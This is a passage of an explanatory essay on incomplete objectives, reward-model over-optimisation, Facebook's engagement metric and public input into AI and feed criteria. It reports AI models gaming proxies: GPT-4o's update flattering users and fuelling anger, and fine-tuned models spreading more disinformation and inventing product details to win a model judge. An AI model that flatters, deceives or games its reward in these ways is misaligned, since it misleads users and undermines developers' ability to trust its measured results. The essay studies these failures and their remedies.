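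- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every value u, the set of feasible states with U of at least u is compact (closed and bounded).
- At least one attribute missing from the objective can fall far enough before it reaches its lowest possible level.

The first condition usually holds when returns diminish. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the value gained from a little more of it, divided by the resources this uses:

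sensitivity = (∂U/∂s) / (∂C/∂s)

where s is the amount of the attribute and C here stands for the total resources used. In the feed it equals 1/(2s), so it is 0.5 when an attribute is at 1 and about 0.07 when it is at 7. If sensitivity falls towards zero as each attribute grows, the first condition holds, provided that value and cost are both sums of separate terms for each attribute and that no attribute ever becomes almost free.

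The theorem doesn't cover every incomplete objective. If the attention constraint were a plain sum instead of a sum of squares, each lost point of well-being would add exactly one point of revenue, so the exchange would do no net harm. The theorem also assumes that nobody changes the objective or stops the machine, and it doesn't predict how soon the harm begins. Still, the theorem's two conditions seem plausible for public discussion, which has diminishing returns to most things and can get much worse than mediocre.

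### How far can developers push a reward model?

Gao and colleagues measured a similar rise and fall in language models. Buying enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, from the InstructGPT project, in place of human judges. It chose between pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on about 90,000 of its choices. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model, whose score was the proxy, and scored the results with the large one, whose score counted as the true reward.

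They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, as in InstructGPT. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. To compare amounts of optimisation, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new model and the starting model, which is the average of the log ratio that InstructGPT's objective penalised. For best-of-n it is

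KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With d as the square root of this divergence, the true reward followed these formulas:

best-of-n: R = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (a − b × log d)

The parameter *a* sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and *b* sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.1, best-of-n gives the following results.

| Distance from the starting model (d) | True reward |
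|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

These values of a and b are only for illustration, since a model would have to write about 200 billion answers to each prompt to reach d = 5. Gao and colleagues tested up to 60,000 answers, where d is about 3.2. They had chosen the formula from tests with no more than 1,000 answers, so its success at 60,000 is good evidence that they hadn't just fitted a curve to existing data.

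The proxy score kept rising after the true reward began to fall, so a developer who watched only the proxy would have noticed nothing wrong. Larger reward models had a smaller b, and more training data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. More surprisingly, a larger language model did not over-optimise any sooner, although the researchers tried only two sizes. They attribute the decline mostly to extremal Goodhart. The setup can't capture the further gap between what labellers choose and what people really want.

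Later researchers have mostly confirmed the pattern. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on preferred and rejected answers. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), these methods also over-optimise, and the reinforcement learning formula fits them well when GPT-4's preferences replace the true reward. Another simple curve fitted about equally well, so the exact formula probably matters less than the rise and fall it describes. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

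Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of human data to the picture. In their theory the largest possible gain is roughly

gain = σ × √(2 × min(K, log(p × M)))

where K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and σ is how much answers vary in quality. Once K exceeds log(p × M), further optimisation brings no more gain and risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

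Because of the logarithm, adding data helps only slowly. If p is 1, 10,000 comparisons support a K of about 9.2. Doubling K takes 100 million comparisons and raises the possible gain by only 41%. Aouad and colleagues ran experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, using a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of people. Their formula accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation. It may not hold for actual residents arguing about a street, because people disagree with each other more than one model's judgments vary.

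### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's News Feed would help people interact more with friends and family, citing research suggesting that this was better for their well-being than passively watching videos. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found a second motive in leaked company documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and Facebook feared that people might eventually leave.

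The company called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. It awarded points for what people did with a post:

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Nieman Lab (2021) also reports that emoji reactions counted five times as much as likes, because Facebook took them as a sign of a stronger emotional impression. Staff set the weights in little more than a month, according to an internal note described by KVIA. They surveyed tens of thousands of users and studied usage data, but also relied on trial and error and their own judgement.

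Suppose a photograph of flower boxes on the closed street gets 300 likes and 5 significant comments, while the angry post about the clinic gets 20 likes and 40 significant comments. Before the multipliers, the photograph scores 450 points and the post scores 1,220, even if every comment on the post is part of a quarrel.

The change worked by Facebook's own standard. Time spent fell, as the company had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. According to one internal memo, people considered posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But many users surveyed in summer 2018 said their feeds had got worse.

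Publishers and political parties adapted to the change. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. One BuzzFeed list of things that white people are supposedly guilty of saying had drawn 16,000 comments, many attacking the list or fighting about race. A Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had led the party to increase its share of negative posts from half to 80%. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that they tried not to attack their opponents harshly but ended up using what worked.

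Some of this evidence comes from people with reasons to blame Facebook. BuzzFeed had lost traffic, and a political party may prefer to blame an algorithm for its own insults. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but this followed the 2017 clashes over Catalan independence, which could have caused much of it. Facebook's spokesman pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed, but a ranking change can still make an old division worse. Facebook's own data scientists, who had no obvious interest in saying so, concluded that the approach had unhealthy side effects on politics and news.

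Before 2018, a long comment was probably a fair sign that two people cared about each other or about the subject. Rewarding comments couldn't create that interest (the causal mechanism), and publishers could provoke comments on purpose (the adversarial mechanism).

Facebook's staff found a partial fix. The algorithm boosted posts that people were likely to comment on or share further down a chain of reshares. Early tests showed that weakening this boost for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. When the team proposed extending it to other subjects, Zuckerberg was open to a test but, according to the team leader's memo, would not launch the extension if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI was the measure that the change was meant to fix.

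### The update that flattered people

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began withdrawing the update. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had made several changes at once, including adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

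A small change in how two rewards are weighted can be enough to make training favour flattery. Suppose a resident asks whether the councillors are cowards. A frank answer scores 7 on the main reward and 6 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the frank answer wins by 6.8 to 6.6. If they are 0.7 and 0.3, the flattering answer wins by 6.9 to 6.7.

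OpenAI's usual checks missed the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive results from users. It had no release test for flattery, although its Model Spec discourages flattery.

The trial with users was also less independent than it looked, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal it had just added to training. A model trained to get high ratings will do well on a test that measures them. The circular use of toxicity scores is a similar problem, since developers use the same tool to filter and to grade.

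OpenAI published no figures that would let outsiders separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, and it calls its explanation an early assessment. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The two explanations are compatible, since people may enjoy a flattering answer when they read it and regret following it a month later.

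### Moloch's Bargain

While OpenAI trained a model to flatter people unintentionally, El and Zou (2025) deliberately trained models to win over an audience in *Moloch's Bargain*, to see what else would change. They gave two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, three tasks: selling a product, campaigning for a candidate and posting about a news story. Each time, the model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 different people, chose between them. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the winning messages. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

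GPT-4o then checked the messages for falsehoods and other problems. The table shows the percentage of messages with each problem before training and after training with comments.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
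| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour in posts | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Most of the problems became more common, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The paper's most striking figure is a 188.6% increase in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. In one post, Qwen changed a reported death toll from at least 78 to 80. Over the same training, its win rate against the original model rose to 57.5%. However, Llama's social media posts became more accurate, and Qwen misrepresented products in only about four more sales pitches out of 1,024.

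The results also depended on how El and Zou described the simulated audience. When they used age, income and education instead of short biographies, populism and misrepresentation still rose, but disinformation in campaigns did not change on average and encouragement of harm fell slightly. So competition for an audience can make a model less truthful, but the experiment doesn't show that it always will.

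Counting populism as a fault is a political choice. El and Zou object that "us versus them" language oversimplifies issues and erodes trust, but Mouffe's followers would ask whether a speech treats the other side as adversaries or as enemies before marking it down.

### When the judge is a model

The audience in this experiment was a model judge, so the results also bear on rubric training. One trained model wrote that a smartwatch case was made of silicone, a detail it had invented. A simulated shopper can't examine the case to check. El and Zou suggest that real users might punish such inventions because they have outside knowledge. They also warn that a simulated audience may give higher scores to messages in its own style, so a higher score could reflect only a closer match with the judge.

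The trained Llama also became more persuasive to real people, who preferred its sales messages to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%, almost exactly the rate the simulation had predicted. The comparisons don't show whether people would have noticed the false claims, because the researchers asked them only which description made them more likely to buy.

A rubric has the same weakness if its judge can't check facts. The engineer's rubric gives two points for evidence, and an invented survey of shoppers would earn them as easily as a real one. In the small *Autorubric* experiment, style and format improved most, perhaps because a model first learns whatever is easiest to show a judge. The engineer could give the judge access to the council's documents, or have it award points only for evidence it can find in them.

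More capable models may find cleverer ways to get high scores from a judge. Gao and colleagues thought the models they tested in 2022 were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and cautioned that their formulas might no longer hold for models that could.

### What reduces the damage?

Adding measures to an incomplete objective helps only if each one catches something the others miss. In the four-attribute feed, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of attributes as the objective, and all of them ended in a loss. OpenAI's extra reward made matters worse by diluting a better one. Developers can also train several reward models and distrust any answer on which they disagree. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which such ensembles, or deliberately pessimistic scores, reduced over-optimisation. But if all the models were trained on labels based on the courtesy team's guide,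 they would agree on the same mistake.

Another remedy is to keep some outcomes out of training and use them only for checking. Facebook's user surveys provided such a check in 2018, revealing dissatisfaction even though the change looked successful by the company's own measure. The engineer could ask residents once a month to describe the other side's case and have opponents mark the descriptions. She would have to avoid using the marks to choose every new version of the feed, because the test would then gradually become a target too. El and Zou suggest checking for bad behaviour during training and suppressing it, but they concede that no set of checks covers every fault.

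Developers can also limit the optimisation itself. The penalty in InstructGPT's objective keeps a model close to its starting point, but Gao and colleagues found that it worked much like stopping training early and gave no more true reward at a given distance from that point. They warn that this finding may depend on their settings. Stopping early still helps if the developer can tell when to stop, which requires some measure of the true reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that harm disappears if the machine leaves every attribute the proxy omits unchanged, but they acknowledge that this is hard to do when those attributes are numerous and unknown. A blunter limit is to forbid some uses. OpenAI's service rejected El and Zou's attempt to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on their election task, but they found no comparable barrier for sales or social media.

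Fresh labels help because the old ones describe answers that the model no longer writes. If a developer splits the optimisation into k rounds and collects new judgements for each, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an extra true reward of

b × d × log k

With a = 1, b = 0.3 and d = 10, one round gives a true reward of 3.1 and four rounds give about 7.3. These figures are calculated, not experimental, and assume that a and b stay the same in every round. The calculation also doesn't address regressional error. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell reach a similar conclusion in theory, if people can revise the objective faster than the machine changes the world and the machine doesn't waste resources.

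Facebook kept revising its meaningful social interactions (MSI) metric. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) lists internal notes on excluding clickbait and bullying from the metric, reducing the influence of angry reactions, and checking changes with surveys about individual comments. But publishers can adapt to each revision, so a platform that takes this approach has to keep revising.

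People who read the output can notice faults that nobody thought to measure, as OpenAI's expert testers did. OpenAI has since promised to block a release over such faults even when the model's measured results are good. The only evidence for this remedy is one case seen in hindsight, and OpenAI hasn't published how often its testers feel uneasy about a model that turns out to be fine. But reading a few hundred answers takes little effort compared with withdrawing a model from everyone who uses it, so a fairly high rate of false alarms would be tolerable.

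### Is a flawed score better than none?

A platform relies on proxies even without a health score. If the engineer sets H's weight to zero, her feed still ranks posts by predicted likes and replies. Meta says Facebook's feed uses thousands of signals to predict what each person will find most interesting. Residents can dispute a written definition of respect more easily than they could dispute thousands of signals.

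The four-attribute feed gives some support for preferring a flawed explicit score. The table shows the final value of U if the machine optimises each objective completely. U starts at 16, and no attribute can fall below zero.

| Objective | Final value of U |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 10 |
| Revenue and engagement quality | 14.1 |
| Revenue, engagement quality and variety | 17.3 |
| All four attributes | 20 |

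The third objective still omits well-being, yet it leaves people better off than they were at the start. If well-being could fall far below zero, this gain could disappear.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that small improvements in the objective are real improvements if the objective contains the attributes with the highest sensitivity and the machine wastes nothing. On a platform that has pursued engagement for years, the neglected attributes probably have the highest sensitivity, so a rough measure of discussion quality could do a lot of good at first.

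Facebook's experience is weaker evidence against explicit scores than it may seem. Although its name suggested well-being, MSI counted comments, reactions and reshares, so Facebook had largely replaced one engagement formula with another. The feeds that ranked posts by their content did slightly reduce hostility, but hardly anyone was writing posts to suit those feeds, whereas publishers and political parties had strong reasons to study Facebook's feed.

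The engineer could therefore start with a small weight on H and raise it in steps as long as residents who haven't seen the scores keep finding the discussions better.

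## Who may set the criteria?

The engineer plans to raise the weight on H only as long as residents find the discussions better, so she has to decide which residents to ask. Their answers may depend on who they are and what they already believe.

### The same posts, different raters

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African-American English, and five contained swear words but no slurs. Participants also answered questions about their beliefs. The table shows how those beliefs correlated with rating the prejudiced posts as racist.

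| Rater's belief or leaning | Correlation with rating the posts as racist |
|---|---|
| Hate speech does harm | 0.53 |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 |
| Offensive speech should be free | −0.47 |
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 |

The last correlation accounts for about a third of the variation in ratings. The rater's own race mattered less. On average, Black raters scored the prejudiced posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and white raters scored them 3.59. The two groups' ratings of racism did not differ significantly. A company that recruits a racially balanced group of raters may therefore still get a group whose beliefs are skewed.

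In a second study, closer to ordinary labelling work, 173 people rated 571 posts. The links were weaker but in the same direction, and conservatives also rated posts in African-American English as more offensive and more racist. Sap and colleagues then compared the ratings with Perspective's toxicity scores. For prejudiced posts, the scores correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of people who scored low (0.17), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Sap and colleagues call the comparison a pilot.

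Both studies asked people for their own impressions and gave them no definition of toxicity. A codebook would probably have narrowed the gaps, but some datasets still show bias against African-American English even though their labellers worked from detailed definitions.

### Six raters against four

Ten raters judge a polite reply arguing that people born abroad should have no say in decisions about their street. The six raters born in the country find it harmless and the four born abroad call it toxic, so the majority vote labels it "not toxic". If the same ten people split the same way on 100 such replies, all 100 will be labelled "not toxic", even though 40% of the votes were for "toxic".

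Majority voting works well when raters disagree out of carelessness, because a different person slips each time and the others outvote the mistake. It works badly when the same people are outvoted every time because their values differ from the majority's. *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1* (2026) also draws this distinction.

Keeping all ten judgements doesn't solve the problem by itself. A model that minimises its squared error would score the reply at 0.4, the average of four ones and six zeros. A platform that hides posts above 0.5 would then leave it up. The score also doesn't show whether the four objectors are a random few or the people the reply is about.

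In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built a classifier that keeps track of who finds a comment toxic. They used 107,620 comments, each rated for toxicity by five people who had reported their gender, race and politics. Two raters of the same comment disagreed about whether it was toxic 36% of the time. The model learns to predict how each rater would score a new comment, much as a film service predicts what each customer will enjoy. The platform then chooses how many of a jury's 12 seats go to each group. The program fills the seats with matching raters and averages their predicted scores. It does this for 100 different juries and takes the median result.

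A jury with five members born abroad would vote seven to five that the polite reply is harmless, and a jury with seven such members would vote the other way. The engineer still determines the outcome by allocating the seats, but other people can now see how she allocates them.

A standard classifier's predictions on a scale from 0 to 4 were off by an average of 0.83 points for Asian raters and 1.12 for Black raters. The jury model's were off by 0.62 and 0.65. Most of the improvement came from modelling individuals. Across all raters, adding information about groups alone cut the error from 0.90 to 0.81, and adding individual raters as well cut it to 0.61. People in the same group evidently disagree a lot, so reserving a jury seat for a group doesn't guarantee that a particular opinion is represented.

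The researchers also asked moderators of online communities to design juries for an imaginary platform. The share of non-white members in the 16 usable juries was 2.9 times that in the original pool of raters, and the juries reversed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions. Most of the reversals involved comments on which raters had disagreed. Nobody can say whether the new decisions were more accurate, because there is no agreed answer to check them against.

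A platform could also choose jurors who favor the result it wants, and Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that racist jurors would produce a racist classifier. They want platforms to publish each jury's composition so that people can challenge it. The model also only predicts how jurors would vote. The people whose judgments it learned from never see the new comment or hear one another's views, which may change a real juror's mind.

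### Five possible authorities

Somebody has to allocate the seats, or write the definition if there is no jury.

Experts can offer scales that other researchers have tested for years, with published questions and results that people can compare over time. Jia and colleagues chose anti-democratic attitudes partly because social scientists had already defined them precisely. But knowing how to measure hostility doesn't give a political scientist the right to decide how much of it a town should have.

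A company is responsible for its product, sees how people use it and can correct a bad rule within days. If it publishes its criteria, outsiders can criticise them, which is part of the argument in OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*. But the company also profits from the result and can rewrite the criteria whenever it likes.

A representative sample of the public gives an equal say to people who would never write to a company but have to live with the result. However, members of the sample usually have little time and may not know how a rule will work in practice.

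Letting each user choose the criteria avoids imposing one group's taste on another. A resident who likes blunt argument can see it even if her neighbour avoids it. This works less well for discussion than for music, because residents need to see some of the same posts to answer each other.

The law can bind a company that would ignore a survey. Citizens can challenge it in court and vote out the people who wrote it. Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 required platforms to remove clearly illegal content. According to Hartmann and colleagues, platforms under this kind of pressure turned to automated systems, so private companies' classifiers ended up applying the law. Law is better suited to banning the worst speech than to ranking the rest. If the council could define healthy discussion, it might well begin by classing posts that call councillors cowards as unhealthy.

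The law could set a minimum, the public could choose the aims, and experts could build the measure. This division seems better than giving the whole job to any one of them, and researchers have tried parts of it.

### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, let members of the public write the principles for a language model. The two organisations recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and geography. They couldn't match by race, and they screened out people with no familiarity with generative AI.

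Participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own after voting on 30. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements. Moderators removed duplicates and statements that were hateful, irrelevant or unintelligible, leaving 275.

Software then sorted participants into two groups according to how they had voted, and scored each statement by

group-aware consensus = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

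where each P is the estimated chance that a member of that group agrees. The cutoff was about 0.72. If 95% of group A and 70% of group B support a statement, it scores 0.67 and fails, even though 87% of all participants would support it if A were twice the size of B. The researchers chose the cutoff to get 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. That is too harsh a description of how it treats the two groups, since strong opposition in either one blocks a statement. But the objection is fair for minorities too small for the software to detect. The ten residents born abroad, for example, couldn't block a statement here, and they couldn't block a post under the Community Notes formula either.

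About half the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people, and more often described good behaviour than bad. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The public's model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes, and the two did equally well on knowledge and mathematics. Human raters found them about equally helpful. The paper labels its ratings of harm inconsistently, so it is hard to tell which model did better on those. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence and Anthropic's declined to answer.

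The experiment does not directly measure whether a model follows its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) reported that researchers had yet to investigate how closely such a model follows any particular principle. Huang and colleagues also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. One contribution, that AI should be respectful, became "Choose the response that is most respectful", which both the courtesy team and the reasons team would have voted for.

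### Aims from the public, rules from experts

*Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024) argues that asking people to choose between a chatbot's answers confuses what they want with what they expect to work. A rater may pick an answer to someone in a health crisis because she believes, perhaps wrongly, that it will save the person's life.

They therefore asked the public only about aims. Around 600 Americans took part in two rounds of discussion and voting on what a chatbot should achieve when people ask about mental health. Seven experts refined the wording between rounds. The researchers kept an aim if it had more than 75% support overall and more than 66% in every demographic group they checked. The final sets of aims had 96 to 98% support. An earlier process that asked the public about a complete policy on mental health reached 76% support.

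The experts then wrote between 9 and 27 rules for each of three kinds of question. A rule's weight for each aim is

weight = share of experts who think it helps − share who think it hurts

and the researchers average this over all the aims. If five of the seven experts think a rule serves an aim, one thinks it does harm and one sees no effect, the weight for that aim is 4/7, or 0.57. GPT-4o judged how well an answer followed each rule, and the weighted average gave the answer's score. On 65 answers, these scores correlated at 0.84 with experts' direct judgements of how well the answers served the aims. The test didn't measure whether the answers helped any patients.

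Mental health is an easier case than the street would be, because nearly everyone wants the person to be safe. Residents might give 96% support both to "Patients should be able to reach the clinic" and to "The air should be clean". By choosing the rules, the experts would then be deciding the town's dispute. Konya and colleagues concede that their process looks for shared aims and leaves conflicting ones to future work.

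Public input also has only as much influence as the company gives it. According to CIP's *AI Risk Prioritization*, OpenAI agreed to consider and respond to the findings of a June 2023 consultation with 1,000 Americans, a commitment that did not require it to follow those findings. OpenAI later ran its own survey and decided what to change in response. In *Collective alignment* (2025), it reports that it surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide, found that they largely agreed with its Model Spec, and made changes where they disagreed.

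### Which public?

A thousand people can't represent the world in any detail. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who chose between answers to everyday requests. People within each country differed widely, but they may disagree less in normal use, because the researchers had selected some of the answers to express opposing values, such as religious tradition and secular reasoning. The English answers of 21 language models leaned almost entirely towards secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of the participants' preferences.

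The range of answers on offer matters for any method that learns from comparisons. Someone who has lost a relative may want an answer that draws on her faith, but her choice can't reveal that if every answer is secular. When the researchers sampled four answers in the usual way, only 15% of the sets on average contained one with traditional values. When they asked a model to write four answers representing "diverse values", the figure rose to 60%. Whoever supplies the options therefore helps set the criteria, even if the public does all the voting.

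Zhang and colleagues used this method to collect 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so other researchers can study the disagreements directly.

*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) covers more countries by starting from an existing survey of values. Language models turned the answers of 100 respondents from each of 20 countries into about 500,000 pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Training on a country's pairs reduced the gap between a model's answers and that country's cultural profile by up to 27.7% compared with strong alternatives. Evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan also found the trained models' answers more typical of their national values.

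But the survey respondents never saw the replies that a machine wrote on their behalf. Typical values are also a doubtful standard for public discussion. If most people in a country think newcomers should have no say in local affairs, a model that reflects national values will favor the polite reply.

### No voting rule meets every condition

Even with a perfect sample, somebody has to combine the answers. The next table shows how three equal groups of residents might rank three definitions of healthy discussion.

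| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopkeepers | Courtesy | Reasons | Compromise |
| Cyclists | Reasons | Compromise | Courtesy |
| Patients | Compromise | Courtesy | Reasons |

Two groups out of three prefer courtesy to reasons, two prefer reasons to compromise, and two prefer compromise to courtesy, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. If the engineer holds a vote between two definitions and then puts the winner against the third, she can make any of the three win by choosing which two to compare first.

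In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that the trouble goes beyond this one voting method. With three or more options and at least two voters, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking and also meet these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's order for two options depends only on how people rank those two.
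- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

Every rule for combining people's preferences has a drawback. Awarding points for first, second and third place avoids circular group preferences, but dropping one option can reverse the order of the other two. Average approval scores contain more information than rankings, so Arrow's theorem doesn't cover them, but people may use the same scale differently. Group-aware consensus ranks statements, but Huang and colleagues used the ranking only to choose which ones to include, so their constitution had no order of priority for conflicting principles.

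The theorem covers every possible set of rankings, and real opinions may be easier to combine. If residents differ only over how strict moderation should be, and each prefers options closer to their own ideal, majority voting gives a consistent order. Even where the theorem applies, some procedures can be better than others. Huang and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel's argument that people who disagree about principles may still accept the ones chosen if the process gave nobody an arbitrary advantage. The engineer would then have to defend the process, including who wrote the options and why she chose that voting rule. As with the rubric's weights, she could try several reasonable rules on the same votes and tell residents if the winner changes.

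### Is it manipulation?

A town could choose its criteria fairly and still object to how the feed uses them. When Piccardi and colleagues changed what people saw on X, participants' feelings about their political opponents changed too, and most participants noticed no difference in the site. A feed that reorders posts to make people warmer towards their opponents gives them no argument to answer. Politicians also try to change how people feel, but their audiences know they are listening to a politician and can argue back.

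Jia and colleagues reply that social media feeds already encode values, usually implicitly, and that their method makes the values explicit and adjustable. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the existing feed is neutral. A company that knowingly keeps a ranking that makes people angrier at their opponents has also made a choice about users' feelings. But the reply shows only that engagement ranking needs a defence too, not that any particular replacement is justified. A critic could still prefer a feed that shows the newest posts first, which isn't designed to change anyone's attitudes.

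Critics also suspect that such a score will favour one party. Jia and colleagues found that their feeds reduced hostility among both liberals and conservatives, and that reordering or removing posts didn't make participants feel that free speech was under threat. Both findings concern readers, but writers have the most to lose. If each side publishes 100 posts and the feed pushes down 30 from one side and 10 from the other, readers on both sides may warm to each other equally while the first side loses more of its audience. This could be fair if that side writes more of the posts the definition is meant to catch, or it could happen because the definition fits that side's style of insult better. The platform would have to publish the figures for each side and let people from both check a sample.

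A platform could also let users choose their own feed. The charge of manipulation is much weaker if people know what a feed is for and switch it on themselves. The default still matters, because few users touch such controls. User choice also doesn't help people whose posts lose readers because of other people's settings. Most readers have no duty to read those posts, but a councillor has more reason to hear from the people his decisions affect, and choosing a calmer feed could cut him off from them.

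None of these replies addresses justified anger. The woman whose mother missed two appointments has a real complaint, and a feed that hides her post could make the town friendlier while the patients still can't reach the clinic. Mouffe's followers would expect this from a system built to reduce conflict. A lower hostility score can't show whether people settled a grievance or stopped hearing about it.

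The engineer can reduce this risk by changing what she counts. Jia and colleagues' codebook raises a post's score for emotion as well as for name-calling, and she could stop counting emotion. She could also ask disabled residents to list the problems they have posted about, and check whether those posts still reach the councillors.
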